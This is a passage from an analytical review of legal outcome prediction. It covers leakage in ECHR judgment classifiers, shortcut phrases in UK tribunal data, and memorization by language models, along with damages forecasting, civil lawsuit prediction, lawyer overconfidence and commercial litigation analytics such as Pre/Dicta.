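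A chronological test doesn't fix this problem, but it does show how well a model handles judgments later than those it was trained on. Medvedeva and two colleagues had built their own support vector machine for nine articles of the Convention, which reached an average accuracy of 75% on a random mix of old and new judgments. When they trained it on older judgments and tested it on newer ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. The law and the disputes that reach the Court change over time, and a random mix hides the effect of those changes. But a model trained on everything up to 2018 would still label a 2019 judgment using text that dates from the end of the case.

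### The same cases before and after judgment

The Strasbourg Court publishes documents about some cases online, often years before it rules on them. When an application passes the first screening and raises an issue that isn't routine, the Court "communicates" it to the government concerned, sending a summary of the facts as the applicant tells them and questions for the government to answer. In one case, it asked Hungary whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. Only about 15–20% of applications reach this stage.

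*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that uses these documents to forecast decisions in pending cases and shows each forecast next to the eventual decision. Medvedeva and McBride reported that the site was 75% accurate, while Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) reported around 70%.

That 2021 paper contains the comparison that the 2016 study lacked. Medvedeva and colleagues collected cases for which they had both the communicated document and the final ruling. They prepared two versions of each case, one using the facts section of the judgment and the other using the communicated document, including its questions. They trained the same three classifiers on each version: a support vector machine and two neural networks, H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, which are small forerunners of today's language models. In every test, they trained the classifiers on cases up to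 one year and tested them on cases from the next. The table gives the best classifier's score for each year, calculated as the average of its F1 scores for violations and non-violations.

| Year of the test cases | Reading the judgment's facts | Reading the communicated document |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

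For comparison, always answering "violation" would score about 0.4. In 2019, H-BERT scored 0.92 on judgments but 0.64 on the same cases before judgment. The neural networks were usually much better than the older support vector machine at classifying judgments, but no better at forecasting. The communicated documents seem not to have contained the information that gave the neural networks their advantage on judgments.

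The forecasts look weaker still when measured by accuracy. In the 2019 test the best forecaster was right in 67% of cases, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 58%. In 2020 the best forecaster was right in 65%, two percentage points less than always answering "violation". That comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, because Medvedeva and colleagues trained them on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, which kept them from learning that violations are more common.

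The 2020 results are also odd because reading the judgment barely helped that year. Medvedeva and colleagues checked whether the 2020 cases were longer, used different words, came from different countries or followed a new Court policy, and found none of these. They called the result an anomaly. Nobody has explained it, but it probably doesn't matter much because the other four years agree so well.

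Some of the usual drop could have come from shorter texts rather than leakage, since the facts in the judgments averaged 2,000 words and the communicated documents 1,800. Medvedeva and colleagues therefore cut the judgments to the same length and reran the support vector machine, which did about as well as before. They also looked at which features had the most weight. The top hundred were mostly phrases of two or three words for judgments, and mostly single words for communicated documents. This is consistent with a classifier that had learned the set phrases of judicial writing, but doesn't prove that it had.

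A more serious difficulty is that a communicated document contains only the applicant's side. By the time of the judgment, the government has replied and the Court has established the facts. A text that includes the government's answer should predict the result better, even if its author had no idea who would win. The drop from 0.92 to 0.64 therefore can't be attributed only to the loss of hints about the outcome, because real information about the dispute was lost too. A forecaster has to do without both, so 0.64 is the fairer measure of what a forecast could achieve.

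### Twelve papers

The wider literature has the same problem. Medvedeva and McBride found 12 suitable papers out of 171 by a generous standard, which required only that a paper's data be appropriate for predicting future decisions, whatever its results. Five of the 12 used coded facts instead of text, as Katz and colleagues had done for the Supreme Court. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private, so nobody could check.

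As one would expect, the twelve papers reported lower scores, between 56% and 79%, than papers on other data, which had reported 99% for French courts and 98% for Strasbourg. Of the twelve, *JURI SAYS* was the only one working from text to score above 70%. Medvedeva and McBride worry that a researcher with an honest 65% may struggle to publish it when others report an inflated 98%. They also mention ADELE, an academic tool for Italian and Bulgarian tax cases. Its users type in their own claims and receive a prediction, although its developers neither trained nor tested it on claims written by users.

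They accept training on judgments, imperfect as these are, as long as the test uses only what a user would have before the decision. They think it would be best to collect documents from pending cases, record the forecasts and wait for the decisions.

### Two hundred phrases

Most courts publish nothing like a communicated document, so researchers who study them have to use judgments. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) asked how much this undermines the results, and tried to measure directly how much the text of a judgment reveals its outcome. Shortcut learning happens when a model gets the right answers from an accidental clue in the data, which in this case would be a phrase such as "claimant failed to".

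Watson and colleagues used judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers over matters such as dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. One judgment often settles several claims, so they predicted each claim separately, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. Workers won 40% of the claims and lost 49%, and the rest ended in some other way, for instance with an order to submit more evidence. For each claim, the models received a few words describing it ("discrimination due to age") and a summary of the facts, about 80 words long. A language model had written the summary from the judgment, with instructions to leave out the result.

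Experts read the 1,128 claims in the test set, and for a quarter of them at least one of two readers still found language that revealed the outcome. All the classifiers but one did better on those claims than on the others. The exception looked only at single words, so it could not recognise phrases such as "was unfairly dismissed", which usually means that the worker won even though each of its words can appear in any summary.

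Watson and colleagues then took the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple classifier used, and had the language model DeepSeek flag every phrase that might disclose the result. It flagged 200 of them, or 4%. With this list they ran three experiments. They trained a classifier on the 200 phrases and nothing else. They took the ordinary classifier, trained on everything, and deleted the phrases from the test claims. And they deleted the phrases before training, so that a new classifier never learned to use them. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the three outcomes:

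| Predictor | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Classifier using all phrases | 0.623 |
| Classifier using only the 200 flagged phrases | 0.561 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones deleted from the test | 0.609 |
| Flagged phrases deleted before training | 0.616 |
| Law PhD students reading the same summaries | about 0.51 |

Always guessing "loss" would score roughly 0.22, so a classifier that was given only short phrases like "respondents failed to" achieved most of the full classifier's improvement over that baseline. It also scored higher than two specialists in employment law. This is strong evidence that a classifier can score respectably without any understanding of the case, as Medvedeva and her colleagues had been saying for years.

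Yet deleting the phrases before training lowered the classifier's score by less than one point out of a hundred, which suggests that it did not depend on them. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments are contaminated but usable if researchers look for leaks and remove them. They also conclude that a classifier without shortcuts can still extract "genuine legal signals".

The experiment doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion. Deleting 200 phrases doesn't undo the judge's other choices in writing the summary, including which facts to mention. If a judge left out an employer's excuse because it turned out to be irrelevant, deleting phrases won't restore it. Other phrases could also carry the same hints as the deleted ones, so the classifier could use those instead with little loss in performance. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier can do without the flagged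 phrases, but not whether it can do without leakage. The Strasbourg comparison is a reason to doubt that it can, because replacing the whole text there lowered the score by far more than one point.

The list of phrases is also rough. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged 30 of them, they agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is close to chance. Some of the flagged phrases may not be leaks. "Unauthorised deduction from", which the classifier associated with winning, looks like part of the name of an ordinary type of wage claim, and a worker would know the type of claim before filing. Part of the 0.561 may therefore be legitimate prediction. With 1,128 test claims, differences of about a point are too small to mean much in either direction. That includes the small loss when the phrases were removed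 from the test, which Watson and colleagues treat as evidence that the classifier relied on them.

### What the human experts were doing

The significance of "outperforming human experts" depends on who the experts were and what information they had. In Watson and colleagues' study, they were law PhD students who had to predict the outcome of each claim from an 80-word summary. Employment lawyers don't advise clients on that basis, since they can ask the client questions and read the contract. The classifier had learned from 32,030 labeled claims how often each kind succeeds and how the summaries of winning claims tend to read. DeepSeek, which got the same inputs as the students and no training on the labeled claims, performed about as well as they did, scoring 0.47, or 0.54 when the prompt included five worked examples.

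An earlier study of the same tribunal gave people a somewhat easier task. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) asked two PhD candidates in employment law to predict 1,371 cases from their facts and claims. The candidates were right 69% of the time, against 24% for random guessing, with an F1 score of 0.67. These results don't show that they were better at prediction than the people in the later study, because they predicted one result per case instead of one per claim. Their F1 score also seems to have counted common outcomes more heavily than rare ones, whereas Watson and colleagues gave the rare "other" outcomes the same weight as wins and losses. Both studies suggest that a careful reader's predictions from a short case summary are well short of certain, even when the summary is based on a text whose writer knew the outcome.

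### Judgments that the model has already read

Language models may also have memorized case outcomes from their training data. Masking phrases in the input text, or replacing it with a document from before the judgment, does not remove this risk. A model given the Court's questions to Hungary about its overcrowded prisons might still reproduce the memorized outcome instead of predicting it.

An ordinary chronological test doesn't help either. It works because the researcher decides which cases the classifier learns from, but the company that built the language model chose its training text, and seldom publishes a list. The researcher usually does know when the training data end, so only cases that the Court decided after that date give a clean test. (The model must also have no access to the web during the test, or it can look the answer up.)

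When Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) began testing language models on Strasbourg cases for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, they found that the models had memorized some of the cases, especially famous ones. They therefore used only 30 judgments about freedom of expression, all published from April 2025 onward, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. About half of these could still be in that model's training data, which run to the end of August 2025. Raina and colleagues explain that all 30 judgments would have been published after an older model's training data ended, but an older model would no longer have been among the best, and a new model always leaves few such cases to test.

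They scored the model on 22 of the cases, using three prompts. The first asked only for an assessment and a decision. The second listed the four steps the Court follows: whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law allowed it to, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The third asked the model to work out the steps from the Court's official guide. The model got 18 cases right with the first prompt and 17 with each of the others. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would also have got 17 right.

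The result is disappointing because the model had so much help. It received the facts from the judgments, five thousand words on average, and a list of the precedents that the Court had cited in its reasoning. Both were written after the outcome was known, and some of the judgments may have been in the model's training data. All of this should have raised its score. But the test had only 22 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Only five of the cases were non-violations, so the test was unlikely to reveal skill even if the model had it.

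Raina and colleagues were more interested in the model's reasoning than in its accuracy. Three senior law students compared its assessments with the Court's and rated their thoroughness. The four-step prompt scored highest, at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the bare prompt. But thorough assessments were no more likely than thin ones to reach the right result. In a Turkish prisoner's case, for example, the four-step analysis reached the wrong result. It relied on a lower court's ruling that the authorities had acted unlawfully, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that ruling. The model's input also left out the parties' submissions, which would have shown that lawfulness was not in dispute in Strasbourg. The Court accepted that prison staff could not be expected to check piles of photocopies for hidden messages, a practical point that Raina and colleagues think the model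 missed.

### How much is a violation worth?

A litigant weighing a settlement also wants to know how much money is at stake. When the Strasbourg Court finds a violation, it can award money for suffering and humiliation, but it has no published formula for the amount. For *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) collected 14,575 decisions on such awards. In the most recent years, about a third of the decisions awarded nothing. They trained their models on judgments up to July 2019 and tested them on 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026. The models received the facts section of each judgment and the list of violated articles, so this was again categorization, and it covered only cases the applicant had already won. Pu and colleagues removed everything in the judgments about compensation.

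Always guessing the median award from the training data gave an average error of €11,006. The best model, a set of decision trees much like the one Lera and colleagues used for American lawsuits, had an average error of €9,881, which is 10% lower. This somewhat understates the improvement, because awards above €50,000 made up only 4% of the test cases but more than half of the model's total error. In the typical case, the model was off by about €2,300, compared with €3,200 for the median guess. Its predictions are therefore useful for ordinary claims, though nearly useless to someone with a very serious one.

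General language models mostly did worse than the median guess. GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt was off by €25,438 on average, even though most of the test judgments came out before its training data ended and it could have memorized the awards. A prompt that led it through the legal considerations reduced the error to €16,266. Some of the mistakes came from plausible arithmetic that the Court doesn't use. In a case with 195 applicants where the Court awarded €7,500, another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, predicted €1.5 million, apparently by multiplying an individual award by the number of people.

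Pu and colleagues also restored the removed material, giving two language-model agents the sums that the applicants had claimed and the Court's reasoning about compensation. The agents' average error fell by about half, to €8,800, and they recognized nearly all the cases in which the Court awarded nothing, after missing almost all of them before. Applicants state their claims before the Court rules, so a real forecaster could have used them, but the reasoning appears only in the judgment. Because the agents received both at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the claims and how much from the leaked reasoning.

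## How predictable are ordinary civil lawsuits?

Hardly any lawsuits reach the European Court of Human Rights or the US Supreme Court. Most civil cases are about things like a car accident, an unpaid invoice or a lost job, and they end in a trial court with little public notice. They still leave a record of dated filings and court orders, so a researcher can pick any day during a case and forecast the outcome from what was on file by then.

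Such records are hard to get in bulk, and earlier projects were narrow. *Using Text Analytics to Predict Litigation Outcomes* (Alexander, al Jadda and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to predict trial-court outcomes in one area of law. The work began in 2018 as a semester-long project for an employment law firm in Atlanta. The study by Lera and colleagues covers seven areas of law in state and federal courts, and it is the best evidence so far on how predictable ordinary lawsuits are.

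### From filing to forecast

Suppose a driver in Ohio has sued a delivery company over a crash, and the company has just filed its answer. The study's language model records details from the answer, including that an individual is suing a corporation over an injury, that an insurer is involved, and whether the company admits fault. The system combines the answer's text with that of earlier filings, looks up how similar cases ended, and forecasts the outcome from the whole record so far. It makes a new forecast after each new filing.

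Lera and colleagues also used the language model to identify how each case ended, based on documents that recorded a judgment, a settlement or a final dismissal, with no further proceedings expected. They dropped any case in which fewer than 60% of those documents agreed on the outcome. The classifier's inputs stop before the first of these documents to guard against leakage, but some late filings still make the outcome easy to forecast. For example, the recorded facts include the case's status, which can be "pending settlement", and forecasting a settlement from that is fair but not very useful.

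### What does 61% amount to?

The model predicts 61% of outcomes correctly, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement", so it makes about 29% fewer errors.

Most of the improvement comes from simple information. Lera and colleagues also trained a version using only basic facts, such as the type of court, the area of law, who the parties were, how much money the plaintiff wanted and the outcomes of any motions. Without the texts, the similar cases or the records of judges and law firms, this version got 58% right, so everything else added three percentage points. The plaintiffs' win rate in similar cases was among the most important features in the full model, but it probably repeats much of the information in the basic facts. For example, if the 50 most similar cases are all claims by companies against individuals over unpaid bills, a model given the type of claim and the types of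 party already has most of that information.

Most of the model's errors were about whether a case would settle. It correctly identified 84% of the filings from cases that settled, with an F1 score of 0.68. Those two numbers imply that it forecast a settlement for about two-thirds of all filings and was right in 57% of those forecasts. Out of every hundred filings, it correctly forecast about 38 settlements and 23 wins or losses. Of the 39 errors, about 28 were settlement forecasts for cases that ended in a win or a loss, and perhaps four confused a win with a loss.

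Some of those 28 errors may be correct forecasts of settlements. When parties settle privately, the court often learns only that the plaintiff has dropped the case, and Lera and colleagues had to count such dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. They mention an earlier estimate, from two federal districts, that about two-thirds of cases settle, compared with 34% in their own sample. If that estimate held here, roughly 32 of the 44 "losses" in every hundred cases would be settlements, and a model that correctly forecast a settlement in one of them would be marked wrong. The same problem makes a forecast of "loss" hard to use. A plaintiff told that the case will probably be lost could reasonably drop it, although some plaintiffs in the same category received money.

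The 61% accuracy is measured across filings, not cases, so a lawsuit with 50 documents counts 50 times as much as a lawsuit with one. Long cases are harder to predict, so the model would probably do somewhat better on the typical case. It would do worse in an unfamiliar court, since accuracy fell to 54% when Lera and colleagues trained the model in some states and tested it in others.

### A measure of uncertainty

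An overall accuracy can't tell a litigant how far to trust the forecast for one particular case. For that, Lera and colleagues use entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

The three p's are the probabilities of a win, a loss and a settlement, and "log" is the natural logarithm. Suppose the model gives the Ohio driver a 90% chance of winning and 5% each for losing and settling. The entropy is 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.15, or about 0.39. If it gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, each term is 0.37 and the entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes. A completely certain forecast has an entropy of zero.

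Lera and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign of a complex case, which is generally reasonable, but entropy doesn't always match what a litigant would call uncertain. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80, while an even split between winning and losing, with no chance of a settlement, has an entropy of only 0.69. Most people would prefer the first forecast because its most likely outcome has a 70% chance, compared with 50% in the second. Lera and colleagues repeated their analysis with a simpler measure, one minus the highest of the three probabilities, and a simpler model, and found the same general patterns.

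Injury cases and other torts (civil wrongs outside contract) had the lowest entropy. Disputes over intellectual property, real estate and business or corporate law had the highest, and contract, employment and bankruptcy cases fell in between. Cases in state courts were more predictable than those in federal courts. Cases between companies were less predictable than those involving individuals or governments, perhaps because companies bring more complicated claims, have more money at stake or litigate more strategically.

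The ranking of torts is surprising because Waldfogel concluded in 1995 that their outcomes were more uncertain than those of contract and property cases. Lera and colleagues explain that the two studies measured different things. Waldfogel inferred the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while this model covers all filed cases. Both findings could be right if the easy injury claims end early and the difficult ones go to a jury.

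### Good forecasts for easy cases

The model's most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right 95 to 97% of the time, but they covered only about one filing in twenty. Its accuracy on the rest was about 59%, so most litigants who consulted such a tool would get a much less reliable forecast.

The one in twenty who would get a confident forecast may not need it. Lera and colleagues suspect that many clear cases are ones that nobody seriously contests. A defendant who has no answer to a claim may not respond, in which case the court can enter judgment for the plaintiff by default, and a judge can dismiss a plainly weak claim early. A company suing over an unpaid bill that the customer has never disputed can guess the result without software. Two companies fighting over a patent would pay a good deal for a reliable forecast, but the model is least likely to produce one for that type of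 case. A confident forecast can still be useful to an insurer with ten thousand claims that wants to know which of them it can stop thinking about.

Adding the texts, the similar cases and the records of judges and law firms made forecasts clearly more accurate where entropy was low, but hardly more accurate in the hard cases, where it was high. The law may leave some disputes open, so that no amount of detail about the facts would decide them. Or the decisive information may be missing from the court's file, for instance because it depends on how a witness will come across. Lera and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

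Another, simpler explanation is that they sorted the cases by the full model's own entropy. Any case in which the extra information made the outcome obvious would have ended up in the low-entropy group. That left the hard group with cases where the extra information hadn't helped, so it is unsurprising that they found no benefit there. Sorting by the basic model's entropy would be a fairer test.

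Lera and colleagues regard 61% as a lower bound, since a forecaster with more information could do better. Their system also makes limited use of the information it has, because it compresses the full text and the summary to eight numbers each before passing them to the classifier. A current language model could process much of the file directly. A fair test would require new cases, because any lawsuit that ended by 2022 may be in the model's training data.

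### More documents, but no more certainty

In ordinary lawsuits, the forecasts based on later filings were more uncertain than those based on earlier ones. This is surprising, because the file grows as a case goes on, and adding the oral argument improved Stiglitz's forecasts.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, suggested that additional filings might themselves add to the uncertainty by bringing in new claims and counterarguments. The revised version, from October, compares cases that ended up equally long, and in those, uncertainty didn't change systematically from the first filings to the last. Clear cases end early, so the ones still running after two years are mostly those that were hard from the beginning. (Patients who have been in a hospital for months are sicker than the average patient, but usually not because of the stay.)

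This is discouraging for litigants, because waiting for the next round of motions won't, on average, produce a clearer forecast from the public record. The parties may still learn a lot, since much of what they hand over in discovery never reaches the court's file, and neither do their negotiations.

Settlement rates also varied with the model's uncertainty, and were highest at middling levels of entropy and lower at both extremes. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that their measure produces some of this pattern by itself. At the highest possible entropy, the model gives each of the three outcomes an equal chance, so if it is well calibrated, a third of those filings come from cases that settle, which is below the 45% average. At the lowest entropy, the low settlement rate means that the model's most confident forecasts were mostly of wins and losses. Lera and colleagues suggest redoing the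 analysis with only the uncertainty between winning and losing.

### How well do lawyers forecast their own cases?

For most litigants, the alternative to a model's forecast is their lawyer's opinion. For *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers called back after the cases ended and compared the results with the goals. In total, 481 lawyers answered both times, 337 of them about civil cases.

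| Lawyers for | Average estimate | Goals met |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendants | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendants | 50% | 44% |
| All | 64% | 57% |

An average gap of seven points is modest, and lawyers for civil defendants had almost no gap. But the lawyers' confidence was only weakly related to the result. The least confident lawyers put their chances at 27% on average and met their goals 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 81% but met their goals in only 63% of cases.

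Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as confident as less experienced lawyers, and were wrong about as often. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fail before estimating their chance of success, but their average estimate was 64.3%, the same as that of the other lawyers. Eighteen lawyers declined to give any reasons. Among those who gave reasons, only 3% listed the skill or preparation of the lawyers on either side first.

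Lawyers may also learn little from their mistakes because they don't notice them. Afterward, 66% said they had achieved their goal, though only 57% had. Two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the outcome.

The study lost 331 of its original 859 lawyers because their trials were postponed until after the research ended, and postponed cases may well differ from those that run on schedule. Lawyers also set their own minimum goals, so a cautious lawyer could set a low one and be right more often. But two earlier studies, of American defense lawyers and of Dutch criminal lawyers, had also found overconfidence. In the Dutch study, confident lawyers did win more often than doubtful ones, and specialists were better calibrated than generalists.

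Eigen and Listokin, in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype and Should They?*, ruled out the explanation that lawyers are optimistic about their cases because they choose the ones they believe in. They studied moot court competitions, in which law students argue an invented case before pretend judges. The organizers at three American law schools had assigned the sides at random, so on average neither group should have had the better case. Afterward, the students overwhelmingly thought that the law favored the side they had argued for. A model of the kind Lera and colleagues built doesn't have this bias, because it makes the same forecast whichever side uses it.

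In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) studied 2,054 Californian cases in which each side rejected the other's last offer and the dispute went to trial or arbitration. The plaintiff got no more than the defendant had offered in 61% of cases, and the defendant had to pay at least as much as the plaintiff had asked for in 24%. Rejecting the offer cost these plaintiffs $43,100 on average and these defendants $1.14 million.

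These figures show how expensive it can be for a defendant to underestimate a claim, but they don't measure the share of forecasts that were bad. A plaintiff who refuses $50,000 for a 30% chance of $500,000 has made a good bet, but will lose it seven times out of ten. Kiser and colleagues also recorded an offer of nothing as zero dollars, so by their definition a plaintiff who was offered nothing and won nothing had made an error. And they could study only cases in which negotiations had failed, where one would expect the worst misjudgments.

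The model's 97% can't be compared directly with the confident lawyers' 63%, because the lawyers had a harder job. They were forecasting cases they expected to go to trial, after many of the easy ones had dropped out, and they had to predict a particular result instead of one of three categories. But they also knew the witnesses and had seen the evidence. A proper comparison would have the model and the lawyers predict the same pending cases on the same day.

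De Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, trained language models on 612,961 appeals from federal small claims courts in Brazil, where most cases are about social security and welfare benefits. The models used the trial judge's decision to predict whether the appeal would succeed. That decision exists before anyone appeals, so this was a real forecasting task. Twenty-two experts who were not lawyers in the cases also made predictions.

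Because the appeal panels uphold 79% of decisions, the researchers measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the outcome, including a constant guess. The best model scored 0.37. The experts scored only 0.13, even though they had no client to please. Most people who lose such an appeal have to pay the other side's legal costs, and many of them are poor, so even a forecast as rough as the model's could spare some of them a hopeless appeal.

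## What do commercial litigation analytics deliver?

Several companies sell statistics and predictions drawn from court records, mainly to law firms, insurers and the legal departments of large companies. This business is known as litigation analytics.

Commercial litigation analytics products mostly provide statistics on past rulings, and lawyers have to work out what those mean for the next ruling. Docket Alarm's sales page *Motion Analytics* advertises a report showing how often a court or judge grants a type of motion and how long the decision takes, broken down by party, case type and law firm. Westlaw, Bloomberg Law and LexisNexis's Lex Machina sell similar figures.

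A smaller group of products predicts particular rulings. Pre/Dicta, a New York company, forecasts how a federal judge will rule on a motion, and Blue J, a Toronto company, built its business on forecasting how courts would treat a tax arrangement. Other tools value claims so that insurers can estimate what a case will cost or plaintiffs' firms can choose which cases to take.

### From the docket to the screen

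When a lawyer looks up how often a federal judge grants motions to dismiss in contract cases, the figure depends on how those cases were coded. Whoever files a lawsuit has to choose one code, out of more than 90, to describe the whole case, according to ABA Journal's *Not all litigation analytics products are created equal*. A company suing a former sales manager may have claims about a contract, a trade secret and a missing laptop, but the case still gets one code. Research that ABA Journal cites found the codes reliable for employment discrimination and intellectual property cases, and much less so for contract, property and injury cases. The judge's "contract" figure will therefore leave out some contract disputes and include some cases that are mostly about something else.

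Vendors get the records from PACER, the federal courts' online system, which charges for access. Docket Alarm's founder estimates that downloading everything would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, so each vendor downloads what its budget allows. Some buy only certain case types, and they can miss a relevant case if the filing lawyer picked the wrong code.

The vendor's software then has to find the judge's order in the docket (the running list of everything filed and decided in the case) and record the result. This is difficult when a judge grants only part of a motion. *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,221 rulings by 23 federal courts in the first half of 2010. The judges denied 25% of the motions, granted 46% in full and 29% in part. The grant rate is 75% if partial grants count as grants, 46% if they count as denials,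 and 65% if the vendor excludes them.

Many of the grants weren't final either. In 35% of the rulings, the judge granted at least part of the motion but let the plaintiff rewrite the complaint. In another 40%, the judge granted at least part without giving the plaintiff that chance. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency that published the study, followed up the same cases and found that the chance to rewrite reduced defendants' success by about ten percentage points. One order can also decide several motions, as a fifth of those from 2010 did. Cecil and colleagues counted each such order once, while a vendor might count every motion. A lawyer who sees a single percentage needs to know which of these choices produced it.

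Some motions are never counted because the parties settle before the judge rules. Settlements themselves are poorly recorded. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) explain in *Settlement as Construct* that the federal courts' database gives each case a single outcome code and doesn't clearly distinguish "settled" from "dismissed voluntarily". If a plaintiff settles with one defendant and loses to another, the database records only one of those outcomes. By training models on 11 million docket entries, Alexander and colleagues found almost 40,000 settlements and similar agreements that were missing from the database. But dockets don't show settlement amounts that the parties kept private or the court sealed.

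All this concerns the federal courts, which share one records system. Each state and county keeps its own records and has its own access rules. *Litigation Analytics* (2023), a comparison by the University of San Diego's law library, described the state coverage of Westlaw and Lexis as limited and listed Bloomberg's as federal only, so a lawyer with a car accident case in a county court might have found nothing about the judge.

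### Six out of ten

Even with perfect records, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge grants a type of motion. If a judge granted 6 of 10 similar motions, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's true grant rate is about 26% to 88%, so telling a client that the motion has a 60% chance would be too precise. A judge with a long-run rate of 26% would still grant six or more out of ten about one time in forty, and a judge with a rate of 88% would grant six or fewer about as rarely. For a judge who had granted 60 of 100, the interval would be roughly 50% to 70%.

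Six grants in ten motions is weak evidence that this judge is unusual. If every judge had a 46% chance of granting each motion, more than a quarter of them would grant six or more of their next ten. Small errors in the data also matter, because if the vendor's records are missing just two denials, the true count is six out of 12.

A better estimate starts from the average for all judges and moves toward this judge's record as the rulings accumulate. For example, one could treat the 46% average as if it were worth 20 earlier rulings:

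(0.46 × 20 + 6) / (20 + 10) = 0.51

The number that should replace 20 depends on how much judges really differ. A vendor with thousands of rulings could estimate that, but a lawyer looking at ten can't, and narrowing the search to cases more like the client's makes the sample even smaller.

### One question, seven products

In 2019, a group of 27 law librarians tested seven analytics products with 16 questions and checked the answers against their own docket searches. One question was how many patent cases the law firm Irell & Manella had brought or defended before Judge Richard Andrews in Delaware since 2007. Bloomberg Law found none, Thomson Reuters' Monitor Suite found 5, Docket Alarm 6, Lex Machina 13 and Docket Navigator 14. Westlaw Edge found 11 if the librarian chose the court before the firm and the judge, but none if the librarian began with the firm and the judge.

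This task involved only counting, not prediction. LawSites' *Legal Analytics Products Deliver Widely Divergent Results, Study Shows* (2019) reports that the librarians blamed much of the disagreement on what they called "the PACER problem". PACER is full of typing errors, it records the same firm under several names, and when lawyers change firms, their old cases may move with them in the records. The librarians did not name a best product, and their advice to buyers included "Assume nothing". Vendors have changed their products a lot since then, so the counts are weak evidence of which is best today. A buyer could still repeat the exercise in an afternoon, using a firm whose cases the buyer already knows.

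### Pre/Dicta's 85%

A Pre/Dicta user enters only a case number. LawSites' *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022) describes a demonstration in which the screen showed the likelihood that the judge would grant the motion (such as 93%) and the expected time to a decision (such as 299 days). The model uses facts about the parties, their lawyers and the judge, including the judge's law school, net worth and politics. It doesn't use the facts of the dispute, and Dewey B Strategic's *Pre/Dicta Adds 3 New Motion Outcome Predictions and Doppelganger AI Capability* (2023) points out that it doesn't use the text of the complaint either.

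Pre/Dicta claimed 86.7% accuracy when it launched in 2022, and said the figure fell by only three percentage points for brand-new judges. It has since advertised 85% accuracy for motions to dismiss across all 94 federal district courts (Pre/Dicta, 2023). Dewey B Strategic reports that the company trained the model on more than 50,000 motions. By 2025 the product covered ten types of motion, but the 85% claim was still about motions to dismiss, according to LawSites' *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025). Neither LawSites article says which rulings the company tested the model on, whether they came later than the training data, or how often always guessing the same outcome would have been right. No one outside the company appears to have published a test of the model.

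The rulings from 2010 give a rough idea of the base rate. If a partial grant counts as a grant, always guessing "granted" is right 75% of the time, and a model with 85% accuracy gets ten more motions right out of every hundred. If only a full grant counts, the best constant guess is "not granted in full", which is right 54% of the time, and the model gets 31 more right. So 85% could be a modest improvement or a large one, depending on a definition that the advertising leaves out. The comparison is approximate because the rulings are old, come from 23 districts and exclude prisoners and people without lawyers.

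A model might do well without reading the complaint because the type of case and the parties' lawyers can indicate how strong a claim is. An experienced firm, for example, can turn weak cases away. The judge's biography is more doubtful evidence. A 1995 study of 2,258 federal civil rights and prisoner cases, cited by Alexander and colleagues, found that judges' characteristics and political party did not predict how the cases ended. In the study by Lera and colleagues, the track records of judges and law firms added little. Neither study looked at rulings on motions, where a judge's habits may matter more.

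Dan Rabinowitz, Pre/Dicta's chief executive, gives the example of a judge who has denied 99% of motions to dismiss in securities cases. He argues that ordinary statistics can't go beyond that rate, while his product can find out what was different about the other 1%, perhaps that a big firm was opposing small plaintiffs. But if the judge had decided a hundred such motions, that 1% would be a single case. With dozens of facts recorded about every case, something will always set that one apart, and nobody can tell from one case whether it mattered. Pre/Dicta can use evidence from similar judges, which helps but makes the forecast less specific to this judge than the sales pitch suggests.

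The product also lets a client change the law firm, keep everything else about the case the same, and see how the forecast changes. The change reflects only that some firms' motions succeed more often, which may be because those firms had better motions to file, but a client could easily read it as the effect of hiring the firm. A forecast can be accurate for the case as it stands and still be wrong about what would happen if the client changed lawyers.

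### Blue J's 90%

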